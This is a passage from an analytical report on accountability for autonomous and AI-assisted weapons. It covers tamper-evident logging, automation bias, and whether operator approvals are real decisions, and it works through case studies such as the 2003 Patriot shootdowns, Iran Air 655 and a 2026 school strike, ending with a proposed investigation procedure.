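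Questioning people is a partial remedy. Malik and colleagues argue that sustaining a false story under repeated questioning in a closed session is harder than fabricating a written notice. They want oversight bodies to interview the staff who reviewed a deployment and ask what they examined and which factors they weighed. They say they know of no direct test of this idea with secret material. It is still plausible, because a commander who never opened the trial report will struggle to say what was in it.

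The most serious objection is that the army suspected of wrongdoing keeps the evidence. Gubrud and Altmann propose that the state keep the full record, while a "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores only the record's digital fingerprint and the time of the command to engage. International inspectors would periodically collect the fingerprints and check that the boxes work. Anyone who stole the inspectors' database would learn nothing about the attacks. If somebody later questioned a strike, the state would hand over the record and the inspectors would check it against the fingerprint.

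On a remotely controlled weapon, a second glass box stores the console's fingerprint and the time of firing. If the console's time stamp is later than the weapon's, the operator's command can't have caused the shot. A drone that explodes would destroy its box, so its control station would have to store both sets of fingerprints.

The scheme requires an international body that doesn't exist. States could create one, but Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Governments that objected to the word "traceable" in a non-binding text are unlikely to admit inspectors to their control rooms soon. Altmann suggests starting more modestly, with a trusted intermediary that holds the fingerprints and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. A state can also act alone by giving the fingerprints to its courts or its national audit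 office. Nayak and colleagues give a weapon full marks for auditing only if the state logs the weapon's actions and keeps the logs, and a body outside the deploying unit can review them.

Independent custody would not stop a determined state from cheating. The state could stage a false record and seal it, and Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. It could also refuse to produce the original, although a court could then be entitled to assume that the original would count against it. It could more easily leave the launch out of the system, but people on the ground can see a burning harvester, and if the custodian holds no fingerprint for that place and hour, the army has to explain why.

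## Judging whether an operator's approval was a real decision

Even an unaltered log may show only that someone pressed "approve". The entry records who pressed the button and when, but it would look the same whether the operator had studied the target for two minutes or pressed the button out of habit.

This problem is most obvious with decision-support systems, which depend on a person's approval. It also arises with supervised autonomous weapons. These attack unless the operator stops them, so the operator's approval may consist only of not intervening.

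### What a real decision needs

An operator makes a real decision only if he was able to refuse and would have refused if he had seen a good reason to. Suppose the army changes the harvester drone so that it sends the operator a picture of each match and waits for his approval. He then needs:

- enough time to compare the picture with the map and the latest reports
- information from some source other than the software, since otherwise he can only repeat its conclusion
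- training in the mistakes the drone makes, so that he knows to look for an unloading pipe
- authority to refuse, without needing permission or damaging his career
- a way to stop the weapon that works before impact

Having plenty of one condition for a real decision, such as time, doesn't make up for lacking another, such as training. An operator with ten minutes and no training may study a picture of a harvester carefully and still mistake the harvester for a gun.

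Wood and Rebera add that even someone with the time and means to intervene may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so Patriot is an autonomous weapon only in this mode.

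When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the defence. According to Hawley, the Army was too pleased with the results and began to rely on automatic mode after the war.

On the night of the first shootdown, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery sent the aircraft a coded signal that friendly aircraft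 answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't display. The crew of the battery fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed.

The crew had little other information to go on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. No one had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it means cut off from other units, not in automatic mode.

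Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry found that they had about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the misclassification to the aircraft's destruction, but that includes the interceptor's flight, so it may be compatible with the inquiry's figure. The inquiry's estimate is probably the best, since the board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder.

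A minute is long enough to look at a screen and ask a question. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Although they were fully trained by the Army's standards, their training hadn't focused on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

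### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, operators at two batteries and a command centre thought they had detected an Iraqi missile near Karbala. According to a US Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Hawley says there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false radar track. If the same interference misled both batteries, their agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed.

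The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. While searching for a missile that didn't exist, its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

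Central Command's summary says instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts could well describe the same words. A log with only the order and the time would be consistent with either account, although in Hawley's nobody decided to fire. To determine which account is right, an investigator would need to know what mode the director's screen displayed and what the director had learned in training about the effect of that order.

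### Crew, designers and command

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder.

The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The others were the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's isolation, its identification procedures, the planning of aircraft routes, and the instructions to aircrew. The board's list is more useful than Central Command's explanation because other people had settled most of these matters before the crew saw anything on their radar.

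The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, criticised the Army for operating Patriot under a "largely automatic" protocol and training operators to trust the software. This arrangement suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, it would have raised about as many false alarms as real ones.

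The board recommended giving operators more control, but it also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. More hesitation may therefore let a real missile through.

Patriot's weakness in identifying friendly aircraft was also already known. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that exercises and tests in the region had revealed it, and recommended that crews operate Patriot manually.

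Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but this information didn't reach operator training. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, and nobody tested whether they could. After 1991 the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to crews with so little training.

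Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and nobody had listened, so he isn't a neutral observer. But the British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and the Army's board support him on the main points. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. This is true even in semi-automatic mode, because an untrained operator's approval is recorded in the log but does little to protect anyone in the air.

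### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 paper by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers.

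Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, people's self-confidence and how the AI system was described also made a difference. This suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting than no course at all, but the study measured knowledge people already had, so its results don't establish what training would do.

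In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, identified one of them from memory, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

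The participants had some reason to change their minds. They had seen each picture for less than a second and didn't know that the advice was random, so they could reasonably have supposed that the robot had seen more than they had. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when nobody tells operators how often a system is wrong.

Automation can also make people overlook things. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that usually alerted them to problems. When the aid failed to announce a critical event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid and faced the same events.

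None of these participants were serving weapon operators, who have more training but also more fatigue and fear. The closest evidence about soldiers comes from the Army's tests of later Patriot software. Hawley reported in 2007 that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still too frequent in one test, and in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script.

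### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. As they described it, Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. It produced names, and people decided whether to attack and carried out the strikes.

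The report relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. According to the sources, the main check was whether the target was a man.

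The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law and its own directives.

A rule that analysts must verify each target doesn't establish how long they spent or what they looked at, so the denial leaves the central question open. The 20-second claim is also unproven, since it rests on anonymous testimony and may not apply to every unit or every month of the war. The army's logs could settle much of this if they recorded when analysts opened and approved each file.

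If the officers' account is accurate, these approvals were not real decisions. An analyst who approved 60 names a day at 20 seconds each would spend 20 minutes on them, and at the reported error rate about six of the names would be wrong. The reported errors included police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. Many of these people were men, so an analyst could hardly have found the errors by checking only that each target was male. A useful check would have looked for the mistakes the system was known to make.

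### The moral crumple zone

When a hurried approval leads to a wrongful death, the person who gave it is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The nearest operator, who may have had little control, takes the blame and so protects the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

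The tactical director in the F/A-18 case nearly ended up in this position. The Army's board recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted, and White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the operators responsible.

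The person nearest the engagement isn't always a scapegoat, though. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) describes how two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. No software chose the target. Each pilot flew past the helicopters once, which investigators later considered too little for a positive identification. The Air Force barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and punished three crew members of a radar aircraft in a similar way. The pilots could apparently have looked again before firing, whereas the Patriot crew had no second source to consult. When an investigation clears an operator, somebody still has to question the people who set the criteria and cut the training if the fault lay with them.

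Logging can worsen the moral crumple zone, in which the operator is blamed for failures they had little control over. A typical log records which operator approved a lethal strike and when, to the nearest second. It may not name the engineer who chose the match threshold or the commander who demanded 100 approvals an hour. An investigator who starts from that log will naturally look at the operator first.

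Reducing operators' accountability would not solve this problem. In a second experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An army should therefore tell its operators that reviewers will judge them on accuracy, not speed, and give them the means to be accurate.

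A few additions to the engagement record would make the operator's situation visible: which evidence he opened, what he thought the object was before he saw the software's label, how many other requests were waiting, and who set the pace. Review rules can help as well:

- Reviewers examine the system's known errors and the operator's workload before they examine his conduct.
- If he approved a target faster than anyone could have checked it, whoever set the pace has to explain why.
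- Nobody disciplines an operator on the evidence of a button press alone.
- A refusal in good faith never counts against him, even if the target turns out to have been genuine.

### Warning signs that a reviewer can compute

An operator's approval rate is the easiest figure to calculate, but it means little until a reviewer compares it with the system's error rate. Suppose that tests found one recommendation in ten to be wrong, and that an operator has approved 60 in a row. If the errors are independent and conditions resemble the tests, the chance that all 60 were right is about 0.2 per cent, so the operator has almost certainly approved at least one wrong recommendation. If the system errs only once in 1,000 recommendations, 60 approvals in a row are unremarkable.

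To judge whether operators spend long enough on each review, the army can time trained operators in an exercise while they carry out every required check. If the quickest of them needs 90 seconds, a median of 20 seconds on real missions strongly suggests that people are skipping checks. A reviewer should also calculate the share of approvals that took less than the quickest time in the exercise, because someone who spends three minutes on most targets and five seconds on the rest will still have a reassuring median.

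At the same 90 seconds per check, nobody can complete more than 40 checks an hour. The number of drones is at best a rough guide to control, though an opinion piece in the Jerusalem Post suggests that a soldier who approves each strike by five drones is clearly in control, while one who supervises 50 or 100 is not. Five drones that all need approval within ten seconds leave less time for judgement than 50 that each need it once a day.

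The most informative measure is whether an operator treats correct and wrong recommendations differently. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an operator who approves 95 per cent of the correct ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones lets through 855 correct and 90 wrong. About 9.5 per cent of the targets he approves are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without him. His 55 refusals may make him look conscientious, but they barely reduce the share of errors. If he had approved only 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations, that share would have fallen to about 3.4 per cent.

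To calculate an operator's detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations he catches, a reviewer has to know which recommendations were wrong, and after a real strike nobody may ever find out. The army can instead plant errors in a simulator, much as airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. It should never do so while a live weapon is connected. Small samples give imprecise estimates. An operator who catches 6 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 30 per cent, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent.

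| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Far more approvals than the system's error rate would justify | The system performs better in this area than it did in tests. |
| Median review time, and share below the minimum | Approvals faster than the required checks allow | A colleague had already checked the target. |
| Requests per operator per hour | More than anyone could check | Several requests concerned the same target. |
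| Share of approvals with supporting evidence opened | The operator rarely looks beyond the software's label | He saw the evidence on another screen. |
| Changes of mind after seeing the software's label | He nearly always adopts its answer, right or wrong | The software had better sensor data. |
| Planted errors caught | He approves wrong targets about as often as right ones | The planted errors were unrealistically hard. |
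| Refusals overruled | Superiors reverse most of them | They had intelligence that he lacked. |
| Stop commands that worked in drills | Some arrive too late | The drill used a poorer radio link than real missions do. |

A reviewer can use these figures to decide whom to question and what to ask, but none of them proves that an operator gave a particular approval without making a real decision. Several innocent explanations are easy to check.

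Operators will also adapt to whatever reviewers count. If the army requires at least 90 seconds per decision, some will just wait until the time has passed. If it expects a certain number of refusals, some will refuse a few targets at random. Planted errors are harder to game if operators can't tell them from ordinary recommendations.

When a weapon is seldom fired, its real missions provide too little data to reveal anything about one operator's habits. US Patriot units, for example, carried out only 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion. A reviewer has to rely on simulations for such weapons, and these need to be harder than the drills those crews had practised. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, asked for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". For example, a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could descend towards a battery that has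 lost contact with its headquarters.

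## Investigating an unintended engagement

After a weapon hits the wrong target, evidence of what went wrong can disappear within hours. The army needs that evidence to work out whether it will happen again, and the victims' families need it to learn why it happened. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, recommends national and possibly international mechanisms for investigation, prosecution and redress, but doesn't set out how an investigation should proceed. The US military's inquiry into an Iranian airliner that one of its ships shot down in 1988 is a useful model, though more for collecting evidence than for acting on it.

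### The procedure

1. Preserve the records. Someone from outside the unit copies the drone's log, the control station's data, the voice recordings and the exact software version before anyone can update or delete them, and lists everyone who handles the copies. Witnesses give a first account before they see the log, since people easily mistake what they have read for what they remember.
2. Reconstruct the timeline. Investigators combine the log entries and the witnesses' statements in one chronology, correct any clock errors and mark where each entry came from. If a witness contradicts the log, they keep both versions and look for the reason.
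3. Compare the weapon's behaviour with its tested limits. It may have broken down, made a mistake about as often as the trials predicted, or operated in conditions that the trials never covered.
4. Ask what each person knew and could change. This includes everyone from the data team to the operator, and investigators should judge them by what they could have known when they made their decisions.
5. Separate fault from accident. A person is at fault if they failed in a duty that they could have met and the failure made the strike more likely. If nobody did, and the procedures that connected them were reasonable, the strike was an accident.
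6. Refer the findings. Possible crimes go to a prosecutor, lesser failures to a disciplinary board, and defects to the officials who manage the contract. Government lawyers consider whether the state owes reparation.
7. Repair the damage. The army corrects the weapon or the procedure, and compensates the victims or their families.
8. Publish the findings, including the evidence for any conclusion that nobody was at fault.

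Some corrective measures can't wait until the seventh step. Starting on the first day, the army should keep the drone away from places similar to the site of the engagement, even though the investigation may later find that the software worked properly.

People who fear prosecution may refuse to say what they knew. Aviation authorities deal with this by separating safety investigations from criminal ones. An army could do the same by giving prosecutors the logs but not the safety team's interviews. Prosecutors would then have to question the witnesses themselves, with the usual legal protections.

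### Five trucks or sixty

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers along a stretch of road. In trials, the drone had mistaken a civilian truck for a launcher once in 200 encounters. The plan assumed five civilian trucks would be in the area, but 60 were there, and the drone destroyed one and killed its driver.

The drone has a 0.995 chance of classifying any one truck correctly. If its errors are independent and it meets each truck once, the chance that it gets at least one of *n* trucks wrong is 1 − 0.995ⁿ:

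- With 5 trucks, 1 − 0.995⁵ is about 2.5 per cent.
- With 60 trucks, 1 − 0.995⁶⁰ is about 26 per cent.

The errors may not be independent, because trucks of the same model covered in the same dust look alike. If the drone would misidentify either all 60 trucks or none, the chance of any error falls to 0.5 per cent, but an error would then make all 60 trucks targets. Whether or not the errors are independent, the chance of at least one can't exceed 30 per cent (60 × 0.5 per cent) as long as the average error rate is 1 in 200.

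The error rate may be less reliable than it looks. If it comes from two errors in 400 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 1,650 and 1 in 56. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error across 60 trucks would then be between about 4 and 66 per cent. This is another reason for investigators to see the raw trial results.

Suppose the officials who approved the drone accepted at most a 5 per cent chance of a wrong engagement on each mission. That limit allows for ten civilian trucks, which together carry a risk of 4.9 per cent. A commander will find "no more than ten civilian trucks" much easier to apply than an error rate of 1 in 200 per truck.

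Who is to blame for the driver's death depends on who had which number. The wreck looks the same in all of these cases.

| Who knew the error rate | Who knew about the 60 trucks | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, who told the army it was 1 in 2,000 | The commander | The designer. On the figure the commander had, the risk was only about 3 per cent. |
| The commander | The commander, from that morning's imagery | The commander, who launched at about five times the accepted risk. |
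| The commander, who put a ten-truck limit in the operator's orders | Only the operator, who saw them on video after the launch | The operator, if he could have aborted and chose not to. |
| The designer, who reported it in an annex that he knew commanders never received | An intelligence officer, who filed the count without alerting anyone | Both of them, and also the commander if she launched without asking for either number. |
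| The commander | Nobody, because a bridge closed after the last imagery and traffic took another route | No one, if the imagery was recent enough and nobody could recall the drone. |

Small changes in the facts can change who is at fault. The operator is at fault only if somebody told him about the limit. Otherwise, he may see 60 trucks on his screen and reasonably assume that the drone will ignore them. He is also not at fault if jamming cut the abort link. In the case of the closed bridge, the commander is at fault if she could have sent a small reconnaissance drone to count the traffic just before the launch but didn't.

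If the designer and the intelligence officer both reported their numbers properly, but to different offices, investigators should examine the role of whoever designed the approval procedure. If there had been only five trucks, the driver's death would have fallen within the risk the army had accepted, and possibly nobody would have been at fault.

If a commander knowingly launches with 60 trucks in the area, there is about a 74 per cent chance that the weapon will hit none of them. Her decision is just as careless when that happens, so an army that investigates only wrong strikes will miss about three quarters of such launches. If the weapon does hit a truck, a national court might treat a known 26 per cent risk as recklessness.

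### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air defence system tracked the aircraft, but the crew identified it and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key. Aegis supported a human decision rather than selecting the target itself. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives the findings of the investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and his superiors' comments on them.

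The Navy preserved the evidence well. According to Fogarty (1988), it delivered the ship's data tapes by hand to a laboratory in Virginia and kept track of who had custody of them. Analysts used the tapes to reconstruct where the aircraft was each second, which buttons the console operators pressed, and what information was available on their screens. Fogarty's team then fitted the witnesses' testimony into this timeline.

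The crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily in its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. One operator kept calling out a falling altitude while his own console showed it rising. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, noted a "direct contradiction" between the tapes and the report the ship sent after the engagement. Without the tapes, investigators would have had much less reason to doubt that report.

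Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the discrepancy. Crist found the most reasonable explanation to be stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening reject information that doesn't fit.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the airliner was labeled an F-14 because an operator picked up a military signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport and attributed it to the airliner taking off there. A sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late.

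Crist concluded that Rogers had made the correct decision given the information he had and the minute or less available to act. He was more critical of the officer who advised Rogers on air defence, who could have glanced at his console and seen that the aircraft was climbing. Crist issued one administrative censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing it because he saw no culpable conduct and because publicity would defeat the purpose of a private letter. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed. As the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported, the Pentagon cleared everyone aboard, and nobody faced prosecution.

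The decision not to prosecute was probably right. The crew believed that a fighter was attacking them, so they lacked the intent required for a war crime. But a court or an independent board could have tested whether the final report of a descending aircraft was pivotal. Crist thought it might have been, but Crowe doubted it because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked.

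The inquiry was weakest in examining the decisions of people who weren't aboard. As in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, they had made important decisions long before the crew saw anything on their screens. The regional task force had told ships to label all aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered it to correct that instruction. Crowe acknowledged that the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into these waters was not a focus of the investigation.

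Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported from leaked findings that the operators were at fault, not Aegis. Choosing between the operators and the machine leaves out the people who designed it. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but that doesn't rule out a bad design. The large displays in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time, and Crowe himself recommended adding a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

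Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, so he was investigating an operation by his own command and reporting to its head. Staff from the Aegis programme office helped analyse how Aegis had performed. Both arrangements made it harder to look for fault higher up. They do not make the findings wrong, and the team did expose the crew's mistakes.

The victims' families received an explanation before they received compensation. According to the Wikipedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay them $61.8 million, about $213,000 for each person killed, without admitting liability.

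### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Unlike the *Vincennes* investigators, who had excellent records, those who looked into the use of a Turkish drone in Libya had very few. A United Nations panel of experts (2021) monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating soldiers of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

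Many commentators asked whether this was the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone, but the panel's wording doesn't establish that. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 hit any particular convoy, and "remotely engaged" could describe a person at the controls. KPBS (2021) noted that the Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually, so even wreckage from a confirmed strike might not show which mode the crew had used. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it wasn't clear whether any soldiers had died. The manufacturer has denied that its drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

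The panel based this part of its report on confidential military sources, UN reporting, research papers, social media commentary and its own analysis, but didn't list any drone logs. Turkey, which supplied the Tripoli forces, either didn't answer the panel's questions about arms supplies or gave little detail.

Malik and colleagues, writing about cyber weapons, distinguish the questions of whose system carried out an operation, which unit or commander deployed it, and whether that commander knew or should have known what it would do. Answering one doesn't answer the others. In Libya, the panel could say which side had the Kargu-2, but its account doesn't identify a commander or a particular strike, so an investigator following the eight steps could hardly proceed beyond the timeline.

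In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu calls the debate about the first fatality from an autonomous weapon misguided, because commanders are accountable for every weapon they use, whether or not anyone supervises it. He suggests asking instead whether such a drone could comply with the law, for example by recognising soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. That is a better question, especially because Haftar's forces were retreating.

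Investigators would need to know which mode the drone was in to decide whom to question. If an operator was flying it, he may have seen a soldier drop his rifle. If it was selecting its own targets, investigators would have to ask why the commander sent it after retreating troops and what she knew about its ability to recognise surrender. With a log entry recording the mode and the time, they could have determined which line of inquiry to pursue.

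### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg report *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published in The Straits Times. The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to targets that people choose in advance, so the case concerns decision support rather than an autonomous weapon. The planners apparently meant to hit a Revolutionary Guard facility and did not know the building was a school.

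The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Other outlets have summarised their account.

The school site had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Reviewers looked at the building again in later years but did not update that database.

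US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, which left little time to catch the error. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that planners used software to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site.

The software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan attacks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on it and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

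If the officials are right, the Pentagon's investigators found that people relied too much on AI, but that doesn't mean that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, and that Central Command says people kept the final decision. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the campaign. It remains unclear whether Maven proposed this target, moved it up the list or simply displayed an entry that had been in the database for years. The system's logs could settle this if they recorded when the target was added to the list, what the staff saw and how long they looked at it.

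In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. On Minab, it cited the failure to take feasible precautions to verify that the target was military. That failure would be a breach whether software or a person had proposed the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and a prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular person intended or knew. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report, saying that only Iran had committed war crimes.

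It is not publicly known whether anyone tested Maven's ability to detect outdated intelligence. If it was never meant to do so, staff were relying on a feature that didn't exist, and investigators should find out who trained them. Palantir has since added tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the version used in February lacked them. Investigators therefore need copies of the software and the database as they were on the day of the strike.

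Much as in the truck example, the analyst who knew that the site had changed also apparently had no say in the strike, and the planners who could have removed the target didn't have the analyst's note. People were still responsible for leaving the two systems unconnected, cutting the civilian-harm teams and setting the pace, so this mismatch doesn't make the deaths an accident. If the officials' account is accurate, several of these people were probably at fault, and people well above whoever approved the target made many of the important decisions.

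### Who should investigate

Investigators should not report to anyone whose decisions they might have to criticise. After the truck strike, officers from another command might be independent enough. Independence is harder to achieve for Minab, because officials told Bloomberg that the pace followed from the administration's order for an overwhelming air assault, and every investigator in the Pentagon ultimately works for that administration. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, describes an independent investigation that interviewed service members, but also reports that the military delayed a related intelligence review.

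A standing board outside the armed forces would be better for serious cases. It would need members with security clearance, engineers who can run the weapon's software, and the power to demand records and question anyone from the operator to the minister. The manufacturer's engineers should explain how the system works but not write the findings about it. International missions are even more independent, but they usually lack the attacker's records. They can examine imagery and wreckage, question survivors, and pressure a government that is hiding its findings.

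The board should also control when it publishes. In October 2026, advisers to the US defence secretary planned to hold back the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay the handover by not declaring the report complete. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to evade.

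Secrecy doesn't explain a delay this long. The Pentagon released a 53-page unclassified version of Fogarty's report only 47 days after the 1988 shootdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### What families can learn

Even if most of the file remains secret, an army can usually tell families:

- which force carried out the strike, and with what type of weapon
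- whether a person or software selected the target
- what the people involved thought they were attacking
- which checks failed, or why the investigators think that none did
- whether anyone faces punishment, and what the army has changed
- how to claim compensation or challenge the findings

A public account of the investigation can leave out sensor settings, informants' names and launch sites. In the Minab case, commercial satellite images already show that the site had become a school, so admitting that the database was out of date would tell an enemy little. Families should at least be told who attacked them. The US government suggested that Iran had hit the school, until weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk missile, even though some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

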